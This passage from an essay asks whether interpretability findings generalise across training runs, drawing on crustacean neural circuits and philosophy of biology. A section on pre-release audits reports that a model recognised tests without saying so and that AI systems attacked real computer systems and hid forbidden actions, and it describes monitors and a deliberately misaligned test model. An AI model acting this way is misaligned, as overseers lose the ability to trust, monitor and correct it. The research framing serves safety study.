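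A convincing test for seeds would start with an agreed list of mechanisms and a forecast of which one each new run will learn. After training, researchers would identify the mechanism by intervention and check whether the forecasts were more accurate than always guessing the most common one. For the question-task networks, the prediction was 72% accurate, only slightly better than the 67% from a constant guess. That prediction also used finished networks and concerned their behaviour rather than the mechanism behind it.

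The best time to forecast a run's outcome may be early in training rather than before it. Data order affected the bracket networks about as much as the initial weights did, so a forecast that ignores it will miss much of what decides the outcome. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a tiny change mattered early in training but not later, which suggests that the outcome becomes settled during training. A forecast made soon after that point could use the effects of both the initial weights and the data order, and developers could still stop the run before paying for the rest.

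## Does biology show that a science can accept individual variation?

Physiology is accepted as a science even though the animals it studies all differ from one another. Defenders of interpretability can make the same argument about networks trained from different seeds. Neuroscience is a good test of this comparison because researchers have spent decades working out how small circuits produce behaviour and have measured how much those circuits vary between individuals.

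### One rhythm, many circuits

A small group of neurons drives muscles that crabs and lobsters use to digest food. These neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in turn. The pacemaker neurons fire first and inhibit the other two kinds, LP and PY. When the pacemaker's burst ends, LP and PY rebound from the inhibition and fire. LP fires before PY because its inhibition comes mostly through a fast synapse (a connection between neurons), while PY's comes mostly through a slow one.

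Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated this circuit with one model neuron of each kind and seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the three leading to PY could have any of six. The number of possible circuits was therefore

5 · 5 · 6 · 5⁴ · 6³ = 20,250,000

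They simulated all of them. The weakest setting removed a synapse, and the strongest practically fixed the receiving neuron's voltage while the input lasted. They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, counting a measurement as normal if it was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

| Simulated circuits | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 20,250,000 | 100% |
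| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures of the rhythm also normal | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among the circuits in the last row, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, had one of its three weakest settings, including zero, in 99.9% of the 452,516 circuits, and never had the strongest. The rhythm therefore seems to depend on this synapse being weak, as it is in real animals.

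Prinz and colleagues also tried narrower criteria. They picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 circuits within 10% of it on all 15 measures. Across those circuits, most synapses still covered the full range of strengths.

The 2.2% figure depends on which settings the researchers chose to try, so it doesn't estimate anything in nature. The simulations also show only that different settings could work, not that real lobsters use them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models was an adequate way to find out. Later measurements did find large differences between animals. Marder (2023) reports in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that any given parameter of the circuit varies two- to sixfold between crabs.

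Still, this variation is milder than much of the variation between seeds. Every crab has an LP neuron that a biologist who knows the circuit can find. In GPT-2 medium, only about 1.3% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other training runs. Two crabs are more like two networks with the same circuit but different weights than two networks with different circuits.

Variation of this kind also makes averages unreliable. Marder describes a set of 2,000 simulated neurons, 164 of which fired a single spike per burst. A neuron built from the average settings of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. Suppose, for example, that a neuron works whenever two of its settings multiply to 4. Settings of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but their averages, 2.5 and 2.5, multiply to 6.25. Li and Shen's blend of two Pythia models failed in a similar way, although each model worked on its own.

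### What heat reveals

Crabs live in water whose temperature changes, and heat affects every part of the circuit, some parts more than others. Between 7°C and 23°C, the rhythm speeds up but keeps its pattern in virtually every crab. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, and Marder reports that it breaks down differently in each animal.

Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used a drug to isolate the pacemaker neurons of 14 crabs from the rest of the circuit, then heated the neurons from 11°C to 31°C. Three pacemakers kept speeding up, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. Some of the seven stopped gradually as their oscillations shrank, while others switched abruptly between full oscillations and none. The differences in speed between animals did not change significantly from 11°C to 19°C, but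 grew sharply above that.

Rinberg and colleagues then built a simple mathematical model of the pacemaker. Versions with slightly different settings behaved almost identically at 11°C but very differently at high temperatures, so hidden differences between the crabs are a likely explanation for their different responses to heat. Some of those differences come from experience. Marder notes that crabs studied in 2006 and 2016 had lost the rhythm completely by 31°C, while those studied in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had it.

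The networks that classified strings of brackets likewise agreed on familiar strings and disagreed on unfamiliar ones. This part of the analogy favours the critics. Someone who had mapped one crab's circuit at 11°C could predict how another crab would behave at that temperature but not how its rhythm would fail, and people who want to make AI systems safe are especially interested in how those systems fail.

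Biologists can still generalise about failures if they examine enough animals. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin et al., 2022) analysed 94,844 20-second recordings from 426 crabs. Some recordings came from undisturbed circuits and others from circuits disturbed by, for example, a change in temperature or acidity or a cut nerve. An algorithm placed similar recordings near each other on a map, and the researchers labelled its regions by hand. Irregular activity fell into recognisable types, such as the LP neuron falling silent while the pacemaker kept bursting.

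They also compared variation between animals with variation within each animal. In 346 undisturbed crabs, every measure of the rhythm varied more between animals than within them, so the differences between animals were not just recording noise. Interpretability researchers need to make the same kind of comparison when they compare circuits from different networks.

### How biologists generalise

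Biologists can generalise about animals that differ by finding a quantity that stays nearly the same across them. The time a lobster's circuit takes to complete one cycle can vary two- to threefold between animals, but the fraction of the cycle that has passed when each neuron starts firing varies much less. A claim about this relative timing therefore applies to lobsters nobody has recorded, which may not be true of a claim about timing in seconds.

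Biologists can also look for a comparison that comes out the same in every individual. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) simulated 100 pyloric circuits with widely different settings. They randomly changed either the synapses or the neurons' own electrical properties by up to a chosen percentage, and counted how often the rhythm survived. Some circuits were more robust than others, but all 100 were more robust to changes in their synapses than to changes in their neurons' properties. Part of this difference may arise because each circuit had fewer synaptic settings (seven) than other settings (27).

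A result that holds for every version of one circuit may not hold for another. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, a study of the circuit that controls a leech's heartbeat, found that synapses were the main influence on the relative timing of the circuit's neurons. The two studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other, but they show why "synapses matter less" would be a poor general rule.

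Biologists comparing species distinguish homologous structures from analogous ones. Homologous structures, like a human arm and a bat's wing, descend from the same structure in a common ancestor, so biologists have reason to expect similar construction even where the function has changed. Analogous structures, like a bird's wing and an insect's, do the same job but evolved separately. Their similarity is evidence about the job, because a problem that unrelated animals solved in the same way probably has few good solutions.

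The same distinction applies to brains. The Transmitter essay *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective*, written by neuroscientists, notes that crows and octopuses manage complex behaviour with very differently organised nervous systems. It recommends starting with homologous cell types, which researchers identify by the cells' active genes, shape and responses. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* took its axes of correspondence from this kind of matching. A comparison of retinas in 17 species found that evolution had mostly changed the proportions of cell types rather than adding or removing types. The differences were larger in the cells that detect complex features than in those that detect light.

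Cells of the same type can still differ. *Inter- and intra-animal variation in the integrative properties of stellate cells* found substantial differences among neurons of one type, both between animals and within the same animal.

The essay's second recommendation is to compare closely related species that live in different conditions. One species of deer mouse lives among dense vegetation and runs from threats, while another lives on open sand dunes and tends to freeze. A region of the midbrain controls escape in the first species but not in the second. Because the species are otherwise so similar, researchers can connect the difference in the circuit to the difference in habitat.

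### Generalising without laws

Some philosophers doubt that biology has any laws. Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, argues that every generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or is distinctively biological and describes a contingent outcome of evolution. For a true generalisation to be a law, nature must also rule out exceptions to it. No solid sphere of enriched uranium is 100 metres across, because that much uranium would explode. There may be no solid sphere of gold that large either, but nothing in nature rules one out. Beatty thinks that distinctively biological generalisations are like the one about gold, in that they may be true but are not laws.

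One of Beatty's examples is the Krebs cycle, a series of eight chemical reactions that organisms use to get energy from food with the help of oxygen. It is extremely common, but some organisms bypass two of the steps. Its spread depended on which enzymes evolved, and evolution could change it again.

Beatty also defends a stronger kind of contingency, in which evolution can produce different outcomes from the same starting point, even under the same selection pressures. This can happen because mutations arise by chance and a problem often has more than one good solution. Darwin thought that orchids had descended from a common form and faced the same need for cross-fertilisation, yet different parts of the flower had evolved to attract or trap insects in different species.

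This closely resembles retraining a network with a new seed. The training setup stays the same, the random choices differ, and several mechanisms may be able to perform the task.

Beatty argues that adding conditions to a biological generalisation, such as "in circumstances where this trait is favoured, it will evolve", does not make it a biological law. His example is Bergmann's rule, which says that within a warm-blooded species, populations in colder climates tend to have larger bodies. A larger body loses heat more slowly for its size. But thicker fur and burrowing also conserve heat, so the rule has exceptions even where its conditions hold. Adding enough genetic and chemical detail might remove the exceptions, but Beatty thinks the result would be a law of chemistry.

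*Laws of biological design* offers a counterexample. The protein shells of spherical viruses contain 60T subunits, where

T = h² + hk + k²

and h and k are whole numbers. T can be 1, 3, 4 or 7, for example, but not 2, so a shell can have 60 or 180 subunits but not 120. The existence of spherical viruses may be an accident of evolution, but any that do exist have to obey the formula. Beatty could reply that this is really geometry. Networks trained on S₅ obey a similar constraint: chance influences which representation a network learns, but a complete circuit for the standard one needs at least 25 neurons whatever the seed.

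Other philosophers accept that biology lacks strict laws but deny that this matters much. Mitchell argues in *Pragmatic laws* that contingency comes in degrees and that what scientists need from a law is a basis for expectations. A generalisation can provide that basis if it is stable enough, even if evolution could have gone differently.

Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, agree with Beatty that strict laws have little place in biology, but point out that biologists still discover regularities they can use to predict, explain and control. Calling a regularity a law does not explain why it holds in some new case. Knowing the mechanism behind it can. They describe a procedure from the philosopher Daniel Steel for deciding whether a finding in one organism applies to another:

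1. Work out the mechanism in the organism that is easier to study.
2. Identify the stages where the two organisms are most likely to differ.
3. Compare the organisms at those stages only.
4. Extrapolate with more confidence the fewer important differences there are.

Checking a late stage first often helps, because an important earlier difference would usually show up there. Researchers who had mapped the "Mary and John" circuit in one network could test the attention heads that carry the answer to the last position in a second network before tracing what feeds into them. This method would miss cases where different early steps produce the same late signal.

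Craver and Kaiser also discuss the view that a textbook diagram of a mechanism is an exemplar, a representative case that biologists expect to vary in other strains and species. On this view, a circuit diagram from one network can be useful without being true of every network. But researchers still have to find out how far the variations go. Beatty observes that biologists often agree that a mechanism exists but disagree about how much of the living world it covers. Interpretability researchers can answer the same kind of question by counting what share of training runs learn a given mechanism.

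### Too few species

Neuroscientists complain that their field studies too few species, much as critics of interpretability complain that it relies on too few models. According to the Transmitter essay, powerful genetic tools led neuroscientists to concentrate from the early 2000s on a few organisms, mainly mice, fruit flies and a small worm. Researchers therefore risk mistaking one species' adaptations for general principles of how brains work.

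The essay's example is a receptor in fruit flies. When researchers had studied it in only one species, it appeared to feed a circuit dedicated to avoiding high temperatures. Comparisons with other fruit fly species showed that the circuit's structure and the temperatures it responds to vary with the temperatures each species prefers.

Studying more flies of the original species would not have corrected this mistake, even if every fly had been identical. Seeds correspond roughly to individuals and recipes to species, so more seeds of GPT-2 small would show what that recipe tends to produce, but not what other recipes do. Nobody knows which recipes, or how many, researchers need to study before they can call a feature general, and the essay acknowledges the same gap for species.

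### Ancestors and recipes

Much of biologists' confidence in extrapolation comes from shared ancestry. Craver and Kaiser note that a mechanism that evolved long ago is likely to be widespread, because many species will have inherited it. Animals of one species also share a developmental programme, so a biologist who finds the LP neuron in one crab can expect to find it in others of the same species.

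Two training runs can share an architecture, data and objective, but they have no common ancestor. These shared conditions act partly like inheritance, but they do not determine which heads or neurons perform which functions. When separately trained networks both develop induction heads, the resemblance is therefore closer to analogy (similarity that arose independently) than to homology (similarity inherited from a common ancestor).

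Independently trained networks have no common ancestor, so inferring that they match in one respect because they match in another is riskier than it is for animals. Two animals with the same kind of forelimb probably share much else by descent, but two networks with induction heads may have little else in common beyond what the training recipe imposes. But because inheritance can't explain why independent runs arrive at the same mechanism, their agreement is better evidence that the recipe makes that mechanism likely.

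Fine-tuned versions of one model do have a common ancestor, because they start as exact copies and are then trained differently. Head 2 in layer 4 of one version descends from the same head as head 2 in layer 4 of another, so the numbering is no longer arbitrary. A map of the original model is a sensible first guess about both versions, but parts with a common origin can come to work differently. The copies of BERT that Juneja and colleagues compared ended up making different kinds of mistake.

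The other big difference is that researchers can experiment more freely on neural networks than on organisms. Anyone with enough computing power can train fifty networks with the same recipe and different seeds, then count the outcomes, whereas nobody can rerun the history of life to see whether orchids would evolve the same flowers. Researchers can also read every weight in a network, copy the network exactly and try a different intervention on each copy. A biologist can measure only some of a crab's conductances, and needs another crab for the next experiment if the first one dies.

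Interpretability researchers who work on small models have less excuse than biologists for studying a single specimen, because they can train another. With the largest models, a second training run may be too expensive. Comparing fine-tuned versions of one model is cheaper, but it misses any variation that arose before fine-tuning.

Olah and colleagues imagine a world in which animals have unrelated anatomies, so comparing them reveals nothing in common. Biologists know the real world is different because they have examined many animals. Marder suspects that some circuit diagrams from 60 or 70 years ago included connections that researchers had observed only once or twice and assumed would hold for other animals. Researchers needed recordings from many crabs and lobsters to establish that the order of the bursts is a general feature and the strength of most synapses is not. Biology's example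 supports interpretability research that compares many trained networks, but it does not justify generalising from one.

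## Is it enough to explain each deployed model separately?

Some defenders of interpretability are willing to give up generalising across training runs. A company that releases a language model gives every user the same weights. If that model deceives people, its developers need to know why, whether or not another seed would have produced a different mechanism. Similarly, finding out why one aeroplane crashed is valuable, especially if thousands of exact copies are still flying.

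Explaining each deployed model separately makes interpretability idiographic, meaning that it studies individual cases rather than general laws. For this to work, researchers have to be able to establish claims about a single network while people still use it, without relying on general claims about other networks.

### Testing claims about one network

Olah and colleagues proposed studying a neural network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about that network and trying to falsify them. They gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detect curves. Images generated to activate these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves. Photographs containing curves and artificial images of curves also activated the neurons. As they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation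 started.

The other three kinds of evidence came from the circuit around the neurons. Olah and colleagues read a procedure for detecting curves from the incoming weights, and they found that later neurons used the output to detect circles and other curved shapes. They also set all the weights of a detector by hand, following their explanation, and it behaved much like the original. None of this required a second network. The neurons may still also respond to something rare that none of the tests included.

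Another of their claims about InceptionV1 has since failed. They described a neuron that detects cars, followed by a layer where the car feature is spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They took this as evidence that the network saves space by storing unrelated features in the same neurons, which they called superposition. Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now rejects that interpretation. If the network were storing the car feature in the dog neurons, a later neuron would have to read it back out, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that none does.

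So a claim about one network can be tested and refuted. But this circuit was the only example of its kind that Cammarata ever saw, and it helped convince much of the field that networks in general pack concepts together arbitrarily. The mistake about one network became more serious when people generalised from it.

### Proofs about one network

For very small networks, researchers can use an explanation of how a network works to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain level. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of several numbers.

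A simplified example shows how an explanation can shorten a proof. Suppose a network receives four numbers between 0 and 63. Running it on every input would prove its accuracy exactly, but there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Now suppose a researcher thinks that one attention head attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. Ignoring complications such as the order of the numbers, the proof needs only two steps:

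1. For each possible last number, calculate the head's attention score for each of the 64 numbers. If a larger number always outscores a smaller one by at least 5, the largest number in the input gets at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98%, of the attention.
2. Calculate how much copying each number raises the score of each possible answer. Check that the right answer still wins if the other 2% of the attention counts against it as much as possible.

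Each step involves 64² = 4,096 values, so the proof uses about 8,000 values instead of nearly 17 million inputs. If the explanation is wrong and the head sometimes gives more weight to a smaller number, the first step fails and the researcher gets no useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that they could grade how faithful an explanation was to the network by how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the real accuracy.

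Gross and colleagues could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies, and the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors that the explanation leaves out and that have no pattern to exploit. A proof has to cover the case where these errors all push in the same direction. A hundred independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10 if their signs are random, but to 100 in the worst case. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

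Wu and colleagues later used the same approach to obtain guarantees about networks trained on S₅. Their program suits the per-model reply because it examines the weights of the network in question. Someone can test an explanation from one seed on another and see whether the guarantee still holds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations produced by any causal method, but add that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

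### Explaining a model before its release

Developers use less rigorous methods on the models they release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that Anthropic used while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method translates a model's activations into ordinary English:

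1. Make two copies of the model under study.
2. Train the first copy to turn an activation into a written description.
3. Train the second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone.
4. Reward the pair for accurate reconstructions.

If the second copy can reconstruct the activation, the description must have preserved much of the information in it. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Auditors need to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The descriptions also concern what a model represents at a given moment, not the circuit that produced it.

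Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team bases monitors of deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text, though it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

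One reason for the change was a growing need to investigate particular incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the context influenced its decision. These questions concern one model, and often one episode, so the answers can be valuable even if they apply to no other network. The team still pursues general knowledge through basic research on how models think and generalise.

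Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that matter directly for the safe development of advanced AI. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested. That research relied on a simple comparison of activations and did not need a nearly complete account of the model.

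These projects support a modest version of the view that it is enough to explain each deployed model separately. Developers can answer some important questions about a particular model before or after release, but they don't explain the whole model.

Even a full explanation of a model's weights might not explain an incident. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that people usually interact with a system that includes a model. The system may also contain other models, tools such as a web browser, and software that chooses among the model's predictions. If several models divide a task, a harmful result may come from how they interact, and studying each set of weights separately could miss the cause.

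### Starting again with each new model

Olah and colleagues feared that, without universality, interpretability would depend on a few important models not changing every year. But the models have kept changing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published work on Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, and by December Lindsey was writing about Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who had worked out how much of an earlier model's reasoning was visible in its text would have had to repeat that work for the new one.

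Speed therefore matters as much as accuracy. If researchers take four months to explain a model that stays in use for a year, the explanation is useful for eight months. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the explanation is useful for only two. Part of it may also apply to the replacement, but relying on that means generalising from one model to another, not explaining each separately.

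Automation could reduce the work of explaining each new model. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them, and can use AI agents to run the experiments. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

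Those percentages depend on what counts as one job and whether weak responses are included. Cammarata contrasts them with a 2023 project that could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the figures don't measure the same thing. Mowshowitz considers the essay an important advance but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. Labelling neurons is also only part of explaining a model, as the networks trained on S₅ showed.

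In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott gives two reasons why researchers would want a theory of how models resemble one another even if software could produce a good explanation of any new model within a day. First, being able to say what makes two models alike is a sign of scientific progress. Second, the software would produce a huge amount of data about individual models, and researchers would need a common vocabulary to make sense of it. Lists of attention heads from a thousand models are hard to compare until researchers decide whether to match the heads by function, by position or by when they formed.

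A safety team with a complete and reliable explanation of its own model would not need a theory that covers other models, even if scientists would value one. But the team would need general knowledge earlier, when deciding how to train the model, because there are no weights to explain before training. Explaining each model separately can therefore reveal a dangerous mechanism only after the developer has paid for the training that created it.

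Trott hopes that researchers will eventually build a classification of models, like a family tree, that predicts which pairs share which mechanisms. This would help even with existing models, because a safety team could start with the parts most likely to have changed since the previous model, much as biologists focus on the stages where two species are likely to differ.

### Models that exist only once

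Developers normally train a large model once with a given recipe. A second run would cost about as much as the first and produce a model with similar abilities, so they have little commercial reason to pay for it. Researchers can study open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, but Trott thinks fixing the shortage of repeated runs will probably require large-scale coordination between institutions.

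As a result, researchers have rarely measured how much the mechanisms of the largest models vary with the seed. The strongest evidence that mechanisms vary comes from much smaller models, so the critics' argument is harder to apply to the largest ones. Defenders can add that nobody will use the versions the developer didn't train.

Training runs with other seeds would be useful when the developer replaces the model. Suppose auditors find a circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and can't find it in the successor. The new training recipe may have removed the circuit, or the circuit may have just happened to form with the first model's seed. With one run of each recipe, the auditors can't tell which, so they don't know whether restoring the old recipe would bring the circuit back.

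A mechanism that often disappears when only the seed changes is also unlikely to survive a change of architecture, data and size. Developers who plan to keep releasing models can therefore treat seed-dependence as an early sign of which explanations they will need to redo.

### Tools that researchers tested on other models

Researchers who explain each model separately can avoid general claims about mechanisms, but they may still rely on a general claim about their tools. They usually trust a tool on a new model because they have seen it work on others.

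The method that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 relies on a pair of translators that start as copies of the model under study, so each new model needs a new pair. But some of the evidence that the method works came from other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the method's descriptions became more informative during training in Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as in Opus 4.6. They also found that AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to be misaligned did better with the method than without it, sometimes even without access to that model's training data.

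A deliberately misaligned model is a good test of an auditing method because the researchers already know what is wrong with it. In a real audit nobody knows this in advance, so trusting the method means assuming that it works about as well on the new model as on the test model, and that natural faults are about as easy to find as planted ones.

The same is true of simpler tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original lens measures how changes in a layer's activations affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in text. The new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Other researchers can use the released code to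 fit a lens to their own models, but they will depend partly on tests that somebody else ran on different networks.

How much this matters depends on how often a tool raises false alarms. Suppose one in ten models has a certain hidden fault, and a tool detects it in 80% of the models that have it. On the models used for testing, the tool also gives a false alarm for 5% of those without the fault. If it raises an alarm about a new model, the probability that the fault is real is

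(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

If the tool gives false alarms for 20% of models like the new one, the probability drops from 0.64 to 0.31. An auditor who examines only the new model sees the same alarm in both cases. To tell which probability applies, the auditor needs to know how the tool performs on similar models.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how interpretability methods that worked on deliberately simple research models failed on real language models. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to God. Teams that mapped the same model reported different results, which can happen when several explanations fit one network equally well.

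Researchers can reduce this dependence by testing a tool on the new model. They can change an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the tool's output suggests, or check whether a different kind of tool gives the same result. They could also train a known fault into a copy of the new model and see whether the tool finds it. This would avoid relying on tests from a different model, but a tool that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones.

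Compact proofs largely avoid the problem, because the proof program examines the network's own weights and its guarantee does not depend on how any other network behaved. But nobody can yet use them to get informative guarantees for large models. So when researchers explain a widely used model, their confidence currently has to rest partly on evidence from other models.

Reusing a method on a new model requires much less similarity between the models than reusing a finding. Doctors can use the same type of scanner on patients with very different injuries. McCann's sparse autoencoder did not transfer directly from one Pythia seed to another, but researchers could have trained a new one on the second seed by the same procedure. General-purpose tools are therefore compatible with variation between seeds. The per-model reply does not depend on strong universality, but it does depend on evidence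 that its tools work on a wide range of networks.

### Science, engineering or both?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability to become more nomothetic. Following the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband, they describe two paths a field can take after its first observations. The nomothetic path is to look quickly for general principles, and the other is to describe and classify more cases. A field can follow both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat physics as the standard example of the first path and note that people often place biology in the second.

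Critics of idiographic work, which studies each model separately, worry that it can end up describing models without explaining them. A researcher who lists every feature in a model may resemble a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact. These critics also argue that fields organised around general laws have tended to progress faster. They accept that a science can reasonably begin with cataloguing, but think researchers eventually have to build a theory.

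The beetle example combines the question of whether researchers study one case or many with the separate question of whether they describe or explain. A catalogue of beetles covers many species without explaining any of them, and a well-tested circuit can explain how a single network does something.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability allows each model to be explained separately. It requires an explanation to be about the model itself, to refer to things that really exist inside it, to trace the causal steps from input to output, and to make falsifiable predictions. An explanation of one network can meet all four requirements.

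An explanation of a single model can also be somewhat general if it covers several of that model's behaviours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for parts, such as induction heads, that help explain how a model performs several tasks. Someone who explained twenty behaviours of one model with the same few mechanisms would have learned more than someone who found a separate, unrelated circuit for each, even if a new seed would have produced different mechanisms.

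Much per-model work is closer to engineering in its purpose. Developers want to monitor a product, fix it or decide whether to release it, and the precision they need depends on the decision, with a safety guarantee requiring more than a rough warning signal. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability can't be purely an engineering activity, because every tool contains some theory. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that a model represents features as directions and that only a few are active at a time. If these general claims about neural networks are wrong, the tool may give misleading results even for the one model its user wants to explain.

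Explaining a single model can use scientific methods for a practical purpose, as a plane crash investigation does. The investigator wants to explain one accident but relies on what others have learned about metal fatigue, and the findings may suggest something new about how aircraft fail.

Cammarata's study of neurons is an attempt at that last step. Cammarata followed individual neurons through training and noticed that they tend to start with one job and take on related ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, and thinks it accounts for most of the neurons that still seem to have unrelated jobs. The idea came from neurons in particular networks, but it is a claim about how networks learn, so researchers can test it by retraining a network with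 another seed and checking whether its neurons develop in the same way.
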